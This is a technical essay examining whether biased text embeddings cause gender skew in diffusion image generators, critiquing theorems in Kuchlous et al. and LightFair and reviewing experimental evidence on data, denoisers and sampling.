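The bound also applies to the share of images that show women, which avoids the problem with corridors and portraits. If 98% of the "female nurse" images show women and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, at least 88% of the "nurse" images show women.

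### How close the embeddings have to be

If $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $T = 1$ and $L = 10$, the neutral embedding must lie within $0.1 / (1 \times 10) = 0.01$ of the embedding of one attributed prompt. For vectors of length 1, that is a cosine similarity of at least 0.99995. Kuchlous and colleagues call the condition "an extremely strong requirement", so they turn to experiments.

The radius is even smaller in realistic settings. A fraction $e^{-T}$ of the original picture survives the noising, so $T = 1$ leaves 37% of it. Getting below 1% requires a $T$ of about 5, which shrinks the radius to 0.0045. Most systems also use classifier-free guidance, which amplifies the difference between the network's predictions with and without the prompt. A guidance scale of $w$ multiplies the difference between two prompts' scores by $w$, so $wL$ replaces $L$. At a scale of 7.5, a common default for Stable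 Diffusion, the radius of 0.01 becomes 0.0013.

We can see how narrow the theorem is even without a value for $L$. Let $D$ be the distance between "male nurse" and "female nurse". The same chain of inequalities applies to these two prompts, whose images barely overlap, so

$$1 - \varepsilon \le \sqrt{T} L D, \qquad \text{and hence} \qquad \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{T} L} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1 - \varepsilon}\, D .$$

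A network that can tell the two groups apart can't have a very small $L$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the theorem therefore applies only if the neutral prompt is within a ninth of the distance between the attributed prompts from one of them. With two groups and target shares of at most one half, $\varepsilon$ has to be below 0.25, so the neutral prompt must be within a third of that distance, which makes it more than twice as close to one attributed prompt as to the other. The invented distances of 0.32 and 0.45 have a ratio of 1.4, so the theorem doesn't apply to that example for any value of $L$.

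### What is known about L

The size of $L$ matters far more than whether a finite $L$ exists, but there seems to be no published measurement of it for the prompt embedding of a text-to-image model. Whether it is finite depends on the architecture. *Gaussian Universality for Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that self-attention layers are not Lipschitz over their whole domain, while *On the Regularity of Attention* (2021) proved that attention is Lipschitz under various assumptions and applied the results to cross-attention. The lack of a Lipschitz bound over the whole domain is probably not a serious obstacle, since real prompt embeddings fill only a bounded region and the proof uses only the average over noisy images that the sampler visits.

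Fu and colleagues instead assume that the true distribution of images varies smoothly with the condition, and they show that the score does too. They also use Girsanov's theorem to get from scores to images. They stop the process slightly before the noise reaches zero because the score can grow without bound there. Theorem 4.5 uses one $L$ for every noise level, so the worst level determines the radius.

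*Lipschitz Singularities in Diffusion Models* (2023) measured Lipschitz constants in diffusion networks and found that they often become infinite near zero noise, but these were with respect to the time input, not the text. One of the nearest measurements comes from *Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* (2026), which trained a small flow-matching model to trace lines. For 30 held-out runs at each problem length, it searched for the small joint change in image state and condition that most altered the predicted velocity. The largest ratio of output change to input change levelled off near 400 and never exceeded 580. These figures measure size by the largest single coordinate, so they don't convert into the $L$ of Theorem 4.5, and a search can only find a lower bound. Still, an $L$ of 400 would put the radius at 0.00025.

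Other evidence suggests that real denoisers distinguish conditions with very similar embeddings. Pham, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers*, examined six transformers that generate pictures of 1,000 ImageNet classes. The vectors that specify the class had an average cosine similarity between 0.90 and 0.99, yet the models drew the right classes. In a model that generates people in given poses and another that generates sound for video, the similarity was above 0.999. These vectors include a noise-level component shared by all classes, which raises their similarity, and they are not outputs of a frozen text encoder. The figures are therefore weak evidence about the distance between "nurse" and "female nurse", but they make it plausible that a denoiser can use small differences.

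The same experiments suggest that the distance between embeddings is a crude guide to how much the images change. They measured the change with FID, which is higher when generated images are further from real ones. Zeroing the two largest of the 1,152 coordinates, both above 5 in magnitude, raised FID only from 7.2 to 7.8, but zeroing all eight coordinates above 1 in magnitude raised it to 524. A single $L$ has to be large enough for the most sensitive direction, even if the difference between "nurse" and "female nurse" lies along a direction that barely affects the output.

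Girsanov's theorem needs fresh noise throughout the process, but many systems use deterministic samplers, where the only randomness is in the starting noise. For these, one can start two prompts from the same noise and bound how far apart the results end up. Mitra, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) did this in *Factored Diffusion Policies* for a diffusion model that plans drone flights. The standard worst-case bound (Grönwall's inequality) multiplied the difference in scores by $10^5$ to $10^6$, which they call vacuous. A bound computed along the actual denoising path multiplied it by 2 to 10, and even that overestimated the measured effect by 10 to 100 times.

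If bounds for image models are similarly loose, two prompts may well produce nearly the same images even when the distance between them is far greater than the radius in Theorem 4.5. A prompt outside the radius may still produce skewed images, though the theorem doesn't prove that it does.

### What balance requires of the embedding

By the contrapositive of Theorem 4.5, if the score is $L$-Lipschitz in the embedding, the groups are distinct and the images for the neutral prompt $b$ are representationally balanced, then the embedding of $b$ is not within $\varepsilon / (\sqrt{T} L)$ of any attributed prompt's embedding. Kuchlous and colleagues summarise this by calling an unbiased embedding a necessary condition for an unbiased model. That is right if "unbiased" means that the neutral prompt's embedding isn't very close to any attributed prompt's, but the theorem doesn't imply that it must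 be equally far from all of them.

An example on a line shows how a biased prompt embedding can still give balanced images. In this example, "male nurse" is at 0, "female nurse" is at 1 and "nurse" is at 0.8, four times as close to the female prompt as to the male one. The share of women in the images is 0% at 0 and 100% at 1. If the share rises in a straight line, "nurse" gives 80% women. But the share can also rise more slowly at first, reach 50% at 0.8 and then climb to 100% over the remaining 0.2. The average slope over that last part is $0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5$, compared with 1 for the straight line.

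| Position of "nurse" | Women, straight line | Average slope needed from "nurse" to 1 for 50% women |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.6 | 60% | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 5 |
| 0.99 | 99% | 50 |
| 0.999 | 99.9% | 500 |

The inequality in the proof implies that the share of women changes by at most $L\sqrt{T/2}$ per unit of distance. With $L = 10$ and $T = 1$, this limit is about 7, which rules out an even split only if "nurse" lies below 0.07 or above 0.93. Between those positions, the theorem allows an even split even when the distances are unequal.

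One might still suspect that no real score function could bend in this way, so here is one that does. Let each "image" be a single number. Men form a bell curve of width 1 around −3 and women one around +3. Let the log-odds of a woman be $-\ln 99$ at "male nurse", 0 at "nurse" and $\ln 99$ at "female nurse", with straight lines between. This gives 1%, 50% and 99% women. If $r$ is the probability that a noisy image came from the women's curve, the score is

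$$s = r\, s_F + (1 - r)\, s_M ,$$

where $s_F$ and $s_M$ are the scores for women and men alone. As the embedding moves, this changes at a rate of $r(1-r)$ times the slope of the log-odds times $s_F - s_M$. The first factor is at most 1/4, the steepest slope is $\ln 99 / 0.2 \approx 23$, and $s_F - s_M$ is at most 6. So the score is Lipschitz with $L \approx 34$. The total variation between the two attributed prompts is about 0.98, so the groups are distinct, and "nurse" is about 0.49 from each, which satisfies Definition 4.2 with target shares of one half. Every assumption of Theorem 4.5 holds, the images are balanced, and the distances are 0.2 and 0.8. Move "nurse" to 0.999 and the same construction needs an $L$ of about 6,900.

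Equal distances are necessary only if the network's output changes as gradually as it can while still separating the groups, which on the line means a slope of 1 everywhere.

### A theorem that equates balance with equal distances

*LightFair* reaches the stronger conclusion. Its Theorem 4.1 concerns what it calls equalized odds, which here means that every group is equally likely to appear for a neutral prompt. (In work on classifiers the same term usually refers to error rates.) For an occupation $c$ with neutral prompt $b$, the theorem states that

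$$\mathbb{P}(a_i \mid b) = \mathbb{P}(a_j \mid b) \iff \| f(a_i, c) - e(b) \|^2 = \| f(a_j, c) - e(b) \|^2$$

for any two attributes. The vector $f(a_i, c)$ stands for the "encoding" of an attribute and an occupation together. In practice, LightFair replaces it with the average CLIP image embedding of pictures generated from the attributed prompt. The distances therefore run from a text vector to the centre of a set of images, not from one text vector to another as in Theorem 4.5. "Nurse" could be equally far from both sets of images and still lie nearer to the words "female nurse".

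Appendix D gives three assumptions. Assumption D.1 carries nearly all the weight. It borrows a formula from stochastic neighbor embedding, a 2002 method for placing data points on a map, in which each point picks its neighbours with a probability that falls with distance. Writing $d_i$ for the distance to group $i$, the proof sets

$$\mathbb{P}(a_i \mid b) = \frac{\exp(-d_i^2 / 2\rho^2)}{\sum_k \exp(-d_k^2 / 2\rho^2)} ,$$

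where $\rho$ is a constant that depends only on the neutral prompt's embedding. Once this formula is in place, the theorem follows in one line, because two of these shares are equal exactly when the distances in them are. The formula has no place for the training pictures or for the way the denoising network responds to the prompt.

The formula also doesn't fix the size of the skew, which depends on $\rho^2$. With squared distances of 0.10 and 0.20 to the female and male groups, it gives about 52% women for $\rho^2 = 0.5$, 73% for $\rho^2 = 0.05$ and 99% for $\rho^2 = 0.01$. It does require the nearer group to always be the larger one. In the borrowing example where "male nurse" had three times as many training pictures, "nurse" was nearer to the female prompt but the images were evenly split, which contradicts this requirement. That example is invented too, but it shows that the formula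 doesn't follow from how diffusion models work.

There is evidence against D.1 from real models. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, changed the guidance scale while leaving the prompt alone. The group shares drifted, both in FLUX.2 and in a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that other researchers had fine-tuned towards equal shares. Letting $\rho$ vary with the guidance scale would not save the formula. If the shares are equal at one scale, the distances must be equal, and the shares should then stay equal at every scale, whatever $\rho$ is. (The centres of the image sets might move somewhat with the scale, but the theorem treats them as fixed encodings.)

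CLIP distance is also a doubtful measure of what the denoising network does. *ELROND* (2026) reports that a straight path through the space of text conditions produced images whose path through CLIP's image space curved strongly. Equal steps in one space were unequal in the other, so a point halfway between two groups by CLIP distance need not be halfway for the image generator.

Assumption D.2 is that the model always draws what the prompt asks for. Good models come close to this for short prompts about common jobs, so it is a reasonable idealisation.

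Assumption D.3 is that attribute and occupation are statistically independent, $\mathbb{P}(a, c) = \mathbb{P}(a)\,\mathbb{P}(c)$. This is false for nurses, and *LightFair* concedes that it is rare in the real world. It defends the assumption only for its own fine-tuning images, which it generates in equal numbers for each attribute. But the denoising network learned about nurses from its original training data, so attribute and occupation would need to be independent in that data.

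The proof doesn't need D.3. It uses independence to get from the probability of "woman" to the probability of "woman and nurse", given the prompt, but these are already equal if the model always draws a nurse, as D.2 requires. Removing D.3 would still leave the problem with D.1.

The appendix also offers a relaxed version, Theorem D.5, in which $\mathbb{P}(a \mid c) / \mathbb{P}(a)$ may differ from 1 by up to $\epsilon$. If the shares are equal, the squared distances then differ by at most

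$$2\rho^2 \ln \frac{1 + \epsilon}{1 - \epsilon} .$$

For the fine-tuning images, where LightFair puts $\epsilon$ below 0.01, this bound is at most about $0.04\rho^2$. For real nurses, 87% of whom are women in the US figures, and a population that is half women, $\epsilon$ is 0.74 and the bound is about $3.8\rho^2$. By the formula in D.1, a gap of that size corresponds to an 87/13 split, so the bound hardly constrains anything. Theorem D.5 also shows only that equal shares imply nearly equal distances. Methods such as LightFair, which equalise distances to try to get equal shares, need the converse.

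### Why an unbiased embedding is not enough

Theorem 4.5 gives only a necessary condition for balance. It shows that a prompt can't produce balanced images if it nearly coincides with one attributed prompt, but it doesn't show that avoiding this guarantees balance. LightFair's equivalence would make equal distances sufficient as well as necessary, but the sufficiency half comes from D.1, which leaves out the training data.

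Suppose that 87% of the training pictures for "nurse" show women and that "nurse" is equally far from "female nurse" and "male nurse". A perfect denoiser then produces 87% women, whereas LightFair's formula gives 50% for equal distances. This mismatch can remain even if attribute and occupation are independent. If 70% of the people pictured in every occupation were men, the two would be independent, but a perfect denoiser would still produce 70% men. Kim and colleagues likewise assume that an ordinary model without guidance follows its data distribution, and find that guidance then shifts the images further towards the majority group.

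Borrowing from neighbouring prompts softens the skew but doesn't remove it. Give the nurse pictures a weight of 0.6 and split the rest equally between the two attributed prompts, as equal distances would suggest. The share of women is then

$$0.6 \times 0.87 + 0.2 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0 \approx 0.72 .$$

If all of the borrowed weight of 0.4 went to "male nurse" instead, the share would be about 52%. With data this skewed, an embedding that leans heavily towards men would give more balanced images than one at equal distances.

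## Do skewed embeddings go with skewed images in experiments?

Theorem 4.5 applies only when a neutral prompt is more than twice as close to one attributed prompt as to the other, and real prompts don't seem to be that skewed. Kuchlous and colleagues found that CLIP's embedding of "nurse" has a cosine similarity of 0.973 with "female nurse" and 0.951 with "male nurse". For vectors of length 1, these are distances of 0.23 and 0.31, so the theorem doesn't apply to this prompt. Whether an embedding skew of this ordinary size also skews the images has to be tested experimentally.

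Training images usually skew the same way as the embedding, and skewed training images are enough to skew the generated images. Separating the two influences requires balancing the training images while leaving the embedding skewed. Only one experiment seems to have done this, and it is small.

### One experiment with balanced pictures

Kuchlous and colleagues trained a diffusion model from scratch on pictures of nurses, philosophers and people in general. They used Stable Diffusion to generate 36,000 training pictures, with 6,000 of men and 6,000 of women in each class. Their prompts kept everything except gender as constant as possible within a class. All the figures were white with black hair. The nurses wore blue scrubs in a hospital, the philosophers wore tweed in a library, and the rest wore grey shirts in front of a plain background. The team shrank the pictures to 64×64 pixels because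 they had limited computing power.

The team used w2vNEWS, the word2vec embedding in which Bolukbasi and colleagues had measured gender bias, instead of CLIP. In that embedding, "nurse" is the second most female-biased occupation and "philosopher" is the fourth most male-biased. After training, the team generated images for three words and discarded any without a recognisable person, a clear gender or the right occupation. Two reviewers then agreed on whether each remaining figure was a man or a woman.

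| Word | Similarity to "man" | Similarity to "woman" | Usable images | Women | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "nurse" | 0.255 | 0.441 | 109 | 59.6% | 50.4% to 68.8% |
| "person" | 0.534 | 0.547 | 139 | 50.4% | 42.0% to 58.7% |
| "philosopher" | 0.290 | 0.176 | 130 | 44.6% | 36.1% to 53.2% |

The shares line up with the embedding, but the samples are small. The intervals in the last column come from the standard formula

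$$p \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

For the nurses this gives 0.596 ± 0.092, which excludes an even split by less than half a percentage point, but an exact binomial test gives a p-value of about 0.055, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The interval for philosophers includes 50%. Comparing the two words gives firmer evidence, since their shares differ by 15 points in the predicted direction, with a p-value of about 0.02. About 1,000 usable images per word would have narrowed each interval to ±3 points.

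The paper's text gives the number of images generated per word as 170, but the caption of the results table gives 200. The printed percentages clearly refer to the usable images, since 65 out of 109, 70 out of 139 and 58 out of 130 reproduce all three exactly, while 59.6% of 170 or 200 is not a whole number of images. The discrepancy therefore affects only the discard rate, which for nurses was either 36% or about 45%.

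Either rate is high enough to affect the result. If the network had drawn 85 female and 85 male nurses, and the reviewers could use only 65 of the women and 44 of the men, they would have reported 59.6% women from a balanced network. This could happen if long hair, which the training prompts gave to every woman, were easier to recognise in a blurry thumbnail than short hair. The results for philosophers count against that explanation, because the same cue should have inflated the share of women there too. Still, the labelling wasn't strictly blind, because whoever discarded images with the wrong occupation had to know which word had produced them.

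The lack of a control with neutral embeddings is a more serious gap. Female nurses might simply have been easier for this network to learn than male nurses, whatever vector stood for "nurse". "Person" is a partial control, as it lies about equally far from "man" and "woman" and gave an even split, but its pictures were different. It would be better to swap the vectors for "nurse" and "philosopher" and train again on the same pictures. If the embedding causes the skew, the nurses should then lean male. Each version would also need several runs, because the intervals above cover only sampling variation within one trained network, and a network trained from different random weights might produce different shares.

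Since w2vNEWS has one vector per word, it had no embedding for a phrase such as "female nurse", so the team trained on each picture under three words. A picture of a female nurse counted as "woman", "nurse" and "person", and one of a woman in a grey shirt as "woman", "person" and "woman" again. Only a quarter of the training examples for "woman" showed nurses. If the model responded to "nurse" with the kinds of pictures it had learned for "woman", three out of four would show a philosopher or a woman in a grey shirt. The reviewers would have discarded these for having the wrong occupation, which may have hidden part of the effect of the skewed embeddings.

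The network's inputs also differed somewhat from the embeddings in the table, because a random projection first reduced the vectors from 300 dimensions to 128. Such a projection typically changes cosine similarities of this size by 0.07 to 0.09. The errors for "man" and "woman" partly cancel if those two vectors are alike, but the lean of "philosopher" in the original embedding was only 0.114, so the projection could have changed it noticeably.

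Kuchlous and colleagues say the experiment confirms that biased embeddings alone can cause biased outputs, though "suggests" would be fairer than "confirms". It is still the most relevant evidence there is, because a perfect denoiser would have produced 50% women for all three words. If the result holds up, a small network trained on 12,000 balanced pictures for a word still relied on what it learned from other words enough to shift the share of women by about ten points. That figure can't serve as an estimate for Stable Diffusion, which had far fewer training pictures for most prompts and so would be expected to rely more on other prompts.

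### Correlations across occupations

The remaining evidence comes from already trained models, where researchers can measure the skew in embeddings and images but control neither. Kuchlous and colleagues used existing Stable Diffusion 2.1 portraits of people in 146 professions. For each profession, they divided the plain prompt's CLIP similarity to its "man" version by its similarity to its "woman" version. This ratio had what they call a mild correlation with the share of men in the portraits.

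A CLIP model also sorted the portraits into men and women. This is a weakness because a labeller that associates scrubs with women may label a nurse as a woman when the nurse's gender is unclear in the portrait. The labels would then match the skew in the embedding more closely than the faces do.

A correlation also doesn't show which ratio goes with balanced images. In a separate check of 12 occupations, Kuchlous and colleagues found that nine leaned male in CLIP's text embeddings, including teacher (0.962 against 0.947) and librarian (0.962 against 0.951). Only nurse, receptionist and hairdresser leaned female. If CLIP puts most occupations somewhat nearer to their male versions, an occupation with an even split of images could easily have a ratio above 1. Adding a constant to every ratio would leave the correlation unchanged, so even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that equal distances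 go with an even split of images.

*LightFair* used 500 images for each of 80 occupations and measured distances from text to generated images, as in its theorem. For each occupation, it took the absolute difference between the distance to images of men and the distance to images of women. The paper describes a clear trend of stronger gender bias in the images where this difference is larger, but its discussion gives no correlation coefficient.

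Taking the absolute value discards the direction. An occupation whose text embedding lay nearer to the pictures of men but whose images mostly showed women would fit the trend as well as one where the two agreed. The measure also depends on the denoising network, since that network drew the reference pictures. If it drew female carpenters in a workshop and male carpenters against a blank wall, the distances would reflect the backgrounds too. (*LightFair* tries to reduce this problem in its repair method by highlighting the person in each picture.)

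*LightFair* goes on to claim that the denoising network amplifies the encoder's bias. For six occupations, it compared the gap between text embeddings with the corresponding gap between average image embeddings, and the second was larger. But the two gaps measure different things. Write $f$ and $m$ for the average embeddings of pictures of women and men, and suppose that a share $p$ of the neutral prompt's images show women and otherwise look like the pictures from the attributed prompts. The average embedding of the neutral images is then $n = pf + (1-p)m$, and

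$$\|n - m\|^2 - \|n - f\|^2 = (2p - 1)\,\|f - m\|^2 .$$

The image gap is thus the skew in the images multiplied by the difference CLIP measures between pictures of men and women. Nothing in the text embeddings is on the same scale, so a larger number for the images than for the text isn't evidence that the denoising network amplifies bias, though it may well do so.

In *MoESD*, Wang and Specia (2024) tried to predict from the text embedding alone whether Stable Diffusion 1.5 draws mostly men or mostly women for each of 153 occupations. The image counts, based on 250 images per occupation, came from Fair Diffusion, which audited Stable Diffusion 1.5, its training data and CLIP (*Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness*). To make each prediction, Wang and Specia applied a matrix designed to cancel the difference between the male and female versions of a prompt,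 then checked whether similarity to the male version or to the female version changed more.

This predicted the majority correctly for 79% of the occupations. That figure is probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the strength of the matrix using the same image counts. The 32 errors include doctor, lawyer and firefighter. Checking only whether the neutral prompt was more similar to its male or its female version gave 72%. The comparison also lists 27% for Euclidean distance, which is almost certainly the same finding with the sign reversed, because a larger distance means a smaller similarity. Always guessing "men" would also do well if most of the 153 occupations skew male in the images, so the 72% is less impressive than it looks compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

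Wang and Specia also ran the test with an ordinary sentence encoder, which places sentences with similar meanings near each other and is not part of Stable Diffusion. It predicted the majority for 70% of the 153 occupations, and CLIP did better by only about three occupations. If the geometry of CLIP's embeddings were the main cause of the skew, CLIP should have predicted the images clearly better than the sentence encoder did. A simpler explanation is a shared stereotype. Text and pictures from the web associate nursing with women, and models trained on them learn that association.

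A correlation like those reported by Kuchlous and colleagues and in *LightFair* would therefore appear even if the denoising network did not use the prompts' positions at all. CLIP's geometry could still have a causal effect alongside the shared stereotype.

### Following the lean from prompt to image

In *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023) measured gender skew at three points within the same model. They wrote prompts in sets of three that differed only in gender, such as "a person at a table", "a woman at a table" and "a man at a table", and generated all three images from the same starting noise. They then checked whether the neutral version was more similar to the masculine or the feminine one in the prompt embedding, the final latent (the compressed image after the last denoising step) and the finished image.

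Most of their prompts came from four collections of image captions: GCC, COCO, TextCaps and Flickr30k. ChatGPT wrote a fifth set, made up of sentences about professions. The table below gives the neutral prompt's similarity to the masculine version minus its similarity to the feminine version, so a positive number means a masculine lean. Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 share an embedding column because they use the same text encoder.

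| Prompt set | 1.4, embedding | 1.4, latent | 2.0 and 2.1, embedding | 2.0, latent | 2.1, latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCC | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0.002 | 0.023 | 0.027 |
| COCO | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| TextCaps | 0.017 | 0.021 | 0.001 | 0.022 | 0.034 |
| Flickr30k | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| Professions | 0.008 | 0.018 | 0.000 | 0.013 | 0.019 |

Wu and colleagues infer that gender bias originates in the text embedding and persists through the generation process. The GCC row does not fit this explanation well. Between versions 1.4 and 2.0, the gap in the embedding shrank by a factor of 11, from 0.022 to 0.002, while the gap in the latent only fell from 0.028 to 0.023. If the latent gap were proportional to the embedding gap, it would have fallen to about 0.003.

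However, similarities from versions 1.4 and 2.0 aren't on a common scale, because version 1.4 uses OpenAI's CLIP and version 2.0 uses OpenCLIP, a larger encoder that other developers trained. In version 1.4 the neutral prompts have an average similarity of 0.909 to the feminine ones and 0.931 to the masculine ones. In version 2.0 the figures are 0.980 and 0.982, so the second encoder places all three kinds of prompt much closer together. Measured by one minus the similarity, the feminine prompts are 32% farther away than the masculine ones in version 1.4 and about 11% farther in version 2.0. The lean therefore shrank by a factor of about three on this measure, compared with 11 for the raw difference in similarity. The denoising network can also enlarge small differences, and it changed between versions too, because a new encoder needs a denoising network trained to work with it.

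The comparison shows that the raw gap in cosine similarity is a poor guide to the skew in the images when the models being compared have different encoders, but it can't show that a smaller skew in the encoder has little effect on the images.

Versions 2.0 and 2.1 allow a cleaner comparison because their prompt embeddings are identical, so the text encoder can't have caused any difference between them. The latent gap is larger in version 2.1 for all five prompt sets, averaging 0.022 compared with 0.016 in version 2.0. Wu and colleagues give no error margins, but five increases out of five are unlikely to be chance, so something after the encoder changes the size of the gap by a third or more.

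A small embedding gap can also accompany a large latent gap within a single model, version 2.0. Wu and colleagues used it to generate images from 1,000 different starting noises for the prompt "person looks at the falling balloons at the conclusion". The embedding gap was 0.001, about half the average for the GCC captions, while the latent gap was 0.040, nearly twice the average.

For the profession prompts on versions 2.0 and 2.1, the embedding gap is zero to four decimal places and, if anything, leans feminine, with similarities of 0.85784 and 0.85783. The latents still lean masculine. This doesn't show that unbiased embeddings produce biased images, because the gap is an average over 811 prompts, in which a feminine lean for one profession can cancel a masculine lean for another. It better supports the conclusion that the images have a masculine offset that the average position of the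 embeddings doesn't explain.

The team made the gendered prompts by adding a word ("a female ecologist"), which moves every later token along by one position. If they compared the embeddings position by position, this shift would explain why the similarities are around 0.86 rather than 0.98, and it could hide a small difference between "male" and "female".

These figures measure how similar the images are, not how many men and women they show. A neutral image can resemble the masculine one because it shows a man, or because the two share a background or objects. Even the direction of the lean depends on the measure. Wu and colleagues describe the masculine lean as consistent across all data sets and models. But when they compared the images by their CLIP embeddings, the neutral images for COCO and Flickr30k were slightly closer to the feminine ones in all three models, by 0.0004 to 0.010.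 On most of their other measures, such as pixel structure, the same neutral images were closer to the masculine ones.

### Language models as text encoders

In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) compared four newer systems, in which a language model reads the prompt (SANA 1.5, Qwen-Image, FLUX.2 and OmniGen2), with four that use CLIP and T5 (two sizes of Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1-dev and FLUX.1 Kontext). Each model generated ten images for each of 1,024 prompts. A quarter of the prompts were plain occupations such as "a botanist", and the others added an attribute, an activity or a long description. A vision-language model then labelled the gender, age, ethnicity and appearance of each figure. From these labels, the team calculated a bias score that runs from 0 for equal shares to 1 for a single group, leaving out any attribute that the prompt named.

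The language-model systems had higher bias scores on average, and Qwen-Image had the highest. All the scores are high, partly because of how the study measures bias. With ten images per prompt, a generator that drew men and women with equal probability would average about 0.25 on a score of this kind. The study also uses three gender categories, and if its target gives each a third, an exactly even split between men and women scores 0.5.

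Park and colleagues repeated the scoring for six of the models with two other vision-language models as judges:

| Model | Text encoder | Judge: InternVL3 | Judge: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | CLIP and T5 | 0.823 | 0.808 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | CLIP and T5 | 0.806 | 0.748 |
| FLUX.1-dev | CLIP and T5 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | CLIP and T5 | 0.842 | 0.886 |
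| SANA 1.5 | Gemma 2 | 0.862 | 0.859 |
| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.867 | 0.897 |

With GPT-4o as the judge, the two language-model systems average 0.878 and the other four average 0.812, a difference of 0.066. But differences among those four are about as large. FLUX.1 Kontext scores 0.080 higher than FLUX.1-dev, and the two sizes of Stable Diffusion 3.5 differ by 0.060. FLUX.1 Kontext also scores higher than SANA, one of the two language-model systems.

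The groups also differ in much more than the encoder. Different developers trained the models on different pictures, and the models vary in size, in the design of the denoising network and in any later tuning towards images that people like. A fair test of the encoder would train the same denoising network on the same pictures with two encoders and compare the shares. The study compared eight finished products instead, so it gives little reason to blame language models as such.

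Park and colleagues' more direct evidence concerns system prompts, the fixed instructions that some of these systems put before the user's words. One might ask the language model to fill in colours, quantities and spatial relations, for example. The encoder processes the instruction too, so it changes the prompt embedding even though the user never sees it. To measure this effect, Park and colleagues averaged the embeddings of words such as "man", "he" and "his", did the same for "woman", "she" and "hers", and compared both averages with the embeddings of occupation prompts. With the system prompt, the similarities were 0.712 to the male words and 0.682 to the female words. Without it, they were 0.705 and 0.692. Removing the system prompt therefore reduced the gap by more than half, from 0.030 to 0.013.

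The images' gender scores barely changed. Across all prompts, the score fell from 0.925 to 0.917 for Qwen-Image and rose from 0.906 to 0.916 for SANA. With InternVL3 as the judge, the average over the four kinds of prompt fell from 0.928 to 0.909 for Qwen-Image and from 0.925 to 0.917 for SANA. The direction of SANA's change therefore depends on the judge.

Park and colleagues conclude that system prompts strongly influence the embeddings and that this leads to biased images. Their numbers support the first half much better than the second. If unequal distances controlled the shares, closing more than half of the gap should have had a visible effect on the images. One excuse is available: the denoising network probably learned from embeddings that included the instruction, so removing it gives the network inputs that it hasn't seen in training. (FairPro, the repair that the paper proposes,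 rewrites the instruction instead of deleting it and changes the images more.)

The team also had the language model continue writing from its internal representation of a neutral prompt, then checked whether the text described a man or a woman. Gendered words were common with the system prompt and much rarer without it. Across the occupation prompts, the demographic attributes in the decoded text matched those in the generated images 64% of the time. Park and colleagues read this as a sign that the bias arises in the text stage and carries over to the images.

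Whether 64% is a lot depends on how often text and images would match by chance, and the paper gives no such baseline. Take gender alone, and suppose that a share $p$ of the decoded texts and the same share of the images are male. If the two were unrelated, they would agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 .$$

A standard correction is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts chance agreement and rescales the rest, so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

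| Male share in both | Agreement by chance | Kappa at 64% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.28 |
| 60% | 52% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.14 |
| 75% | 62.5% | 0.04 |
| 80% | 68% | −0.13 |

If the male share is about 76%, chance alone would give 64% agreement. That share is plausible for a list of 256 occupations with many engineers, technicians and drivers. Chance agreement could be even higher for ethnicity if both the texts and the images mostly depict white people. Without the underlying shares, we can't tell whether the 64% reflects a modest association or none.

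Even agreement well above chance would not establish the cause. A language model that writes "he" for a plumber and an image model that draws a man could each have learned the association from its own training data. Researchers could check this with a comparison like the one Wang and Specia make with a sentence encoder, by decoding text from a language model that the image generator doesn't use and seeing whether that text matches the images just as often.

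## How much of the skew comes from the data, the denoising network and the sampling?

A skew could also come from outside the text encoder. Most of the nurses in the training pictures may be women, the denoising network may learn some pictures better than others, and the sampler may exaggerate whatever the network has learned. The more of the skew these account for, the less the position of the prompt embedding can explain.

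### Training pictures and their captions

Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 learned from LAION, a public collection of captioned pictures from the web, so researchers can compare the model's images with its data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, did this for 62 occupations. For each one, they took 500 random training pictures whose captions mention the occupation, and generated 500 images with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". CLIP labelled perceived gender in both sets. If $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated images and $T$ the percentage in the training pictures, the amplification is

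$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50| .$$

Women make up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% of those in the generated images. These shares are 25 and 40 points below an even split, so $A = 40 - 25 = 15$ points. The average $A$ over all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points for version 1.4, which suggests that the model considerably amplifies the gender imbalance in its training data.

Most of this gap arises because the sampled captions differ from the test prompts. About 60% of the captions state the person's gender, whereas the prompts never do. Caption writers mention gender more often when it is unusual for the job. For example, 68% of the captions for female mechanics mention it, compared with 30% for male mechanics. For engineers, women appear in 40% of the pictures whose captions state a gender but in only 10% of the others, the same share as in the model's images.

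Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with training captions that were more like the prompts. In one version they removed captions with gender words, in another they used a sentence encoder to pick the 500 captions closest in wording to each prompt, and in a third they did both.

| Training captions used | Amplification, version 1.4 | Amplification, version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
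| Random captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Captions closest to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Closest captions without gender words | 4.35 | 3.59 |

About two thirds of the apparent amplification disappears, and the rest depends heavily on the prompt. For version 1.4, the remaining amplification is 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of". Using the training captions themselves as prompts reduced the amplification to 0.68 points, or to 2.05 points for captions without gender words.

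This is roughly what the ideal-denoiser argument predicts. The generated images are still skewed because the pictures with neutral captions are more skewed than the occupation's pictures as a whole, and the model reproduces their skew fairly closely.

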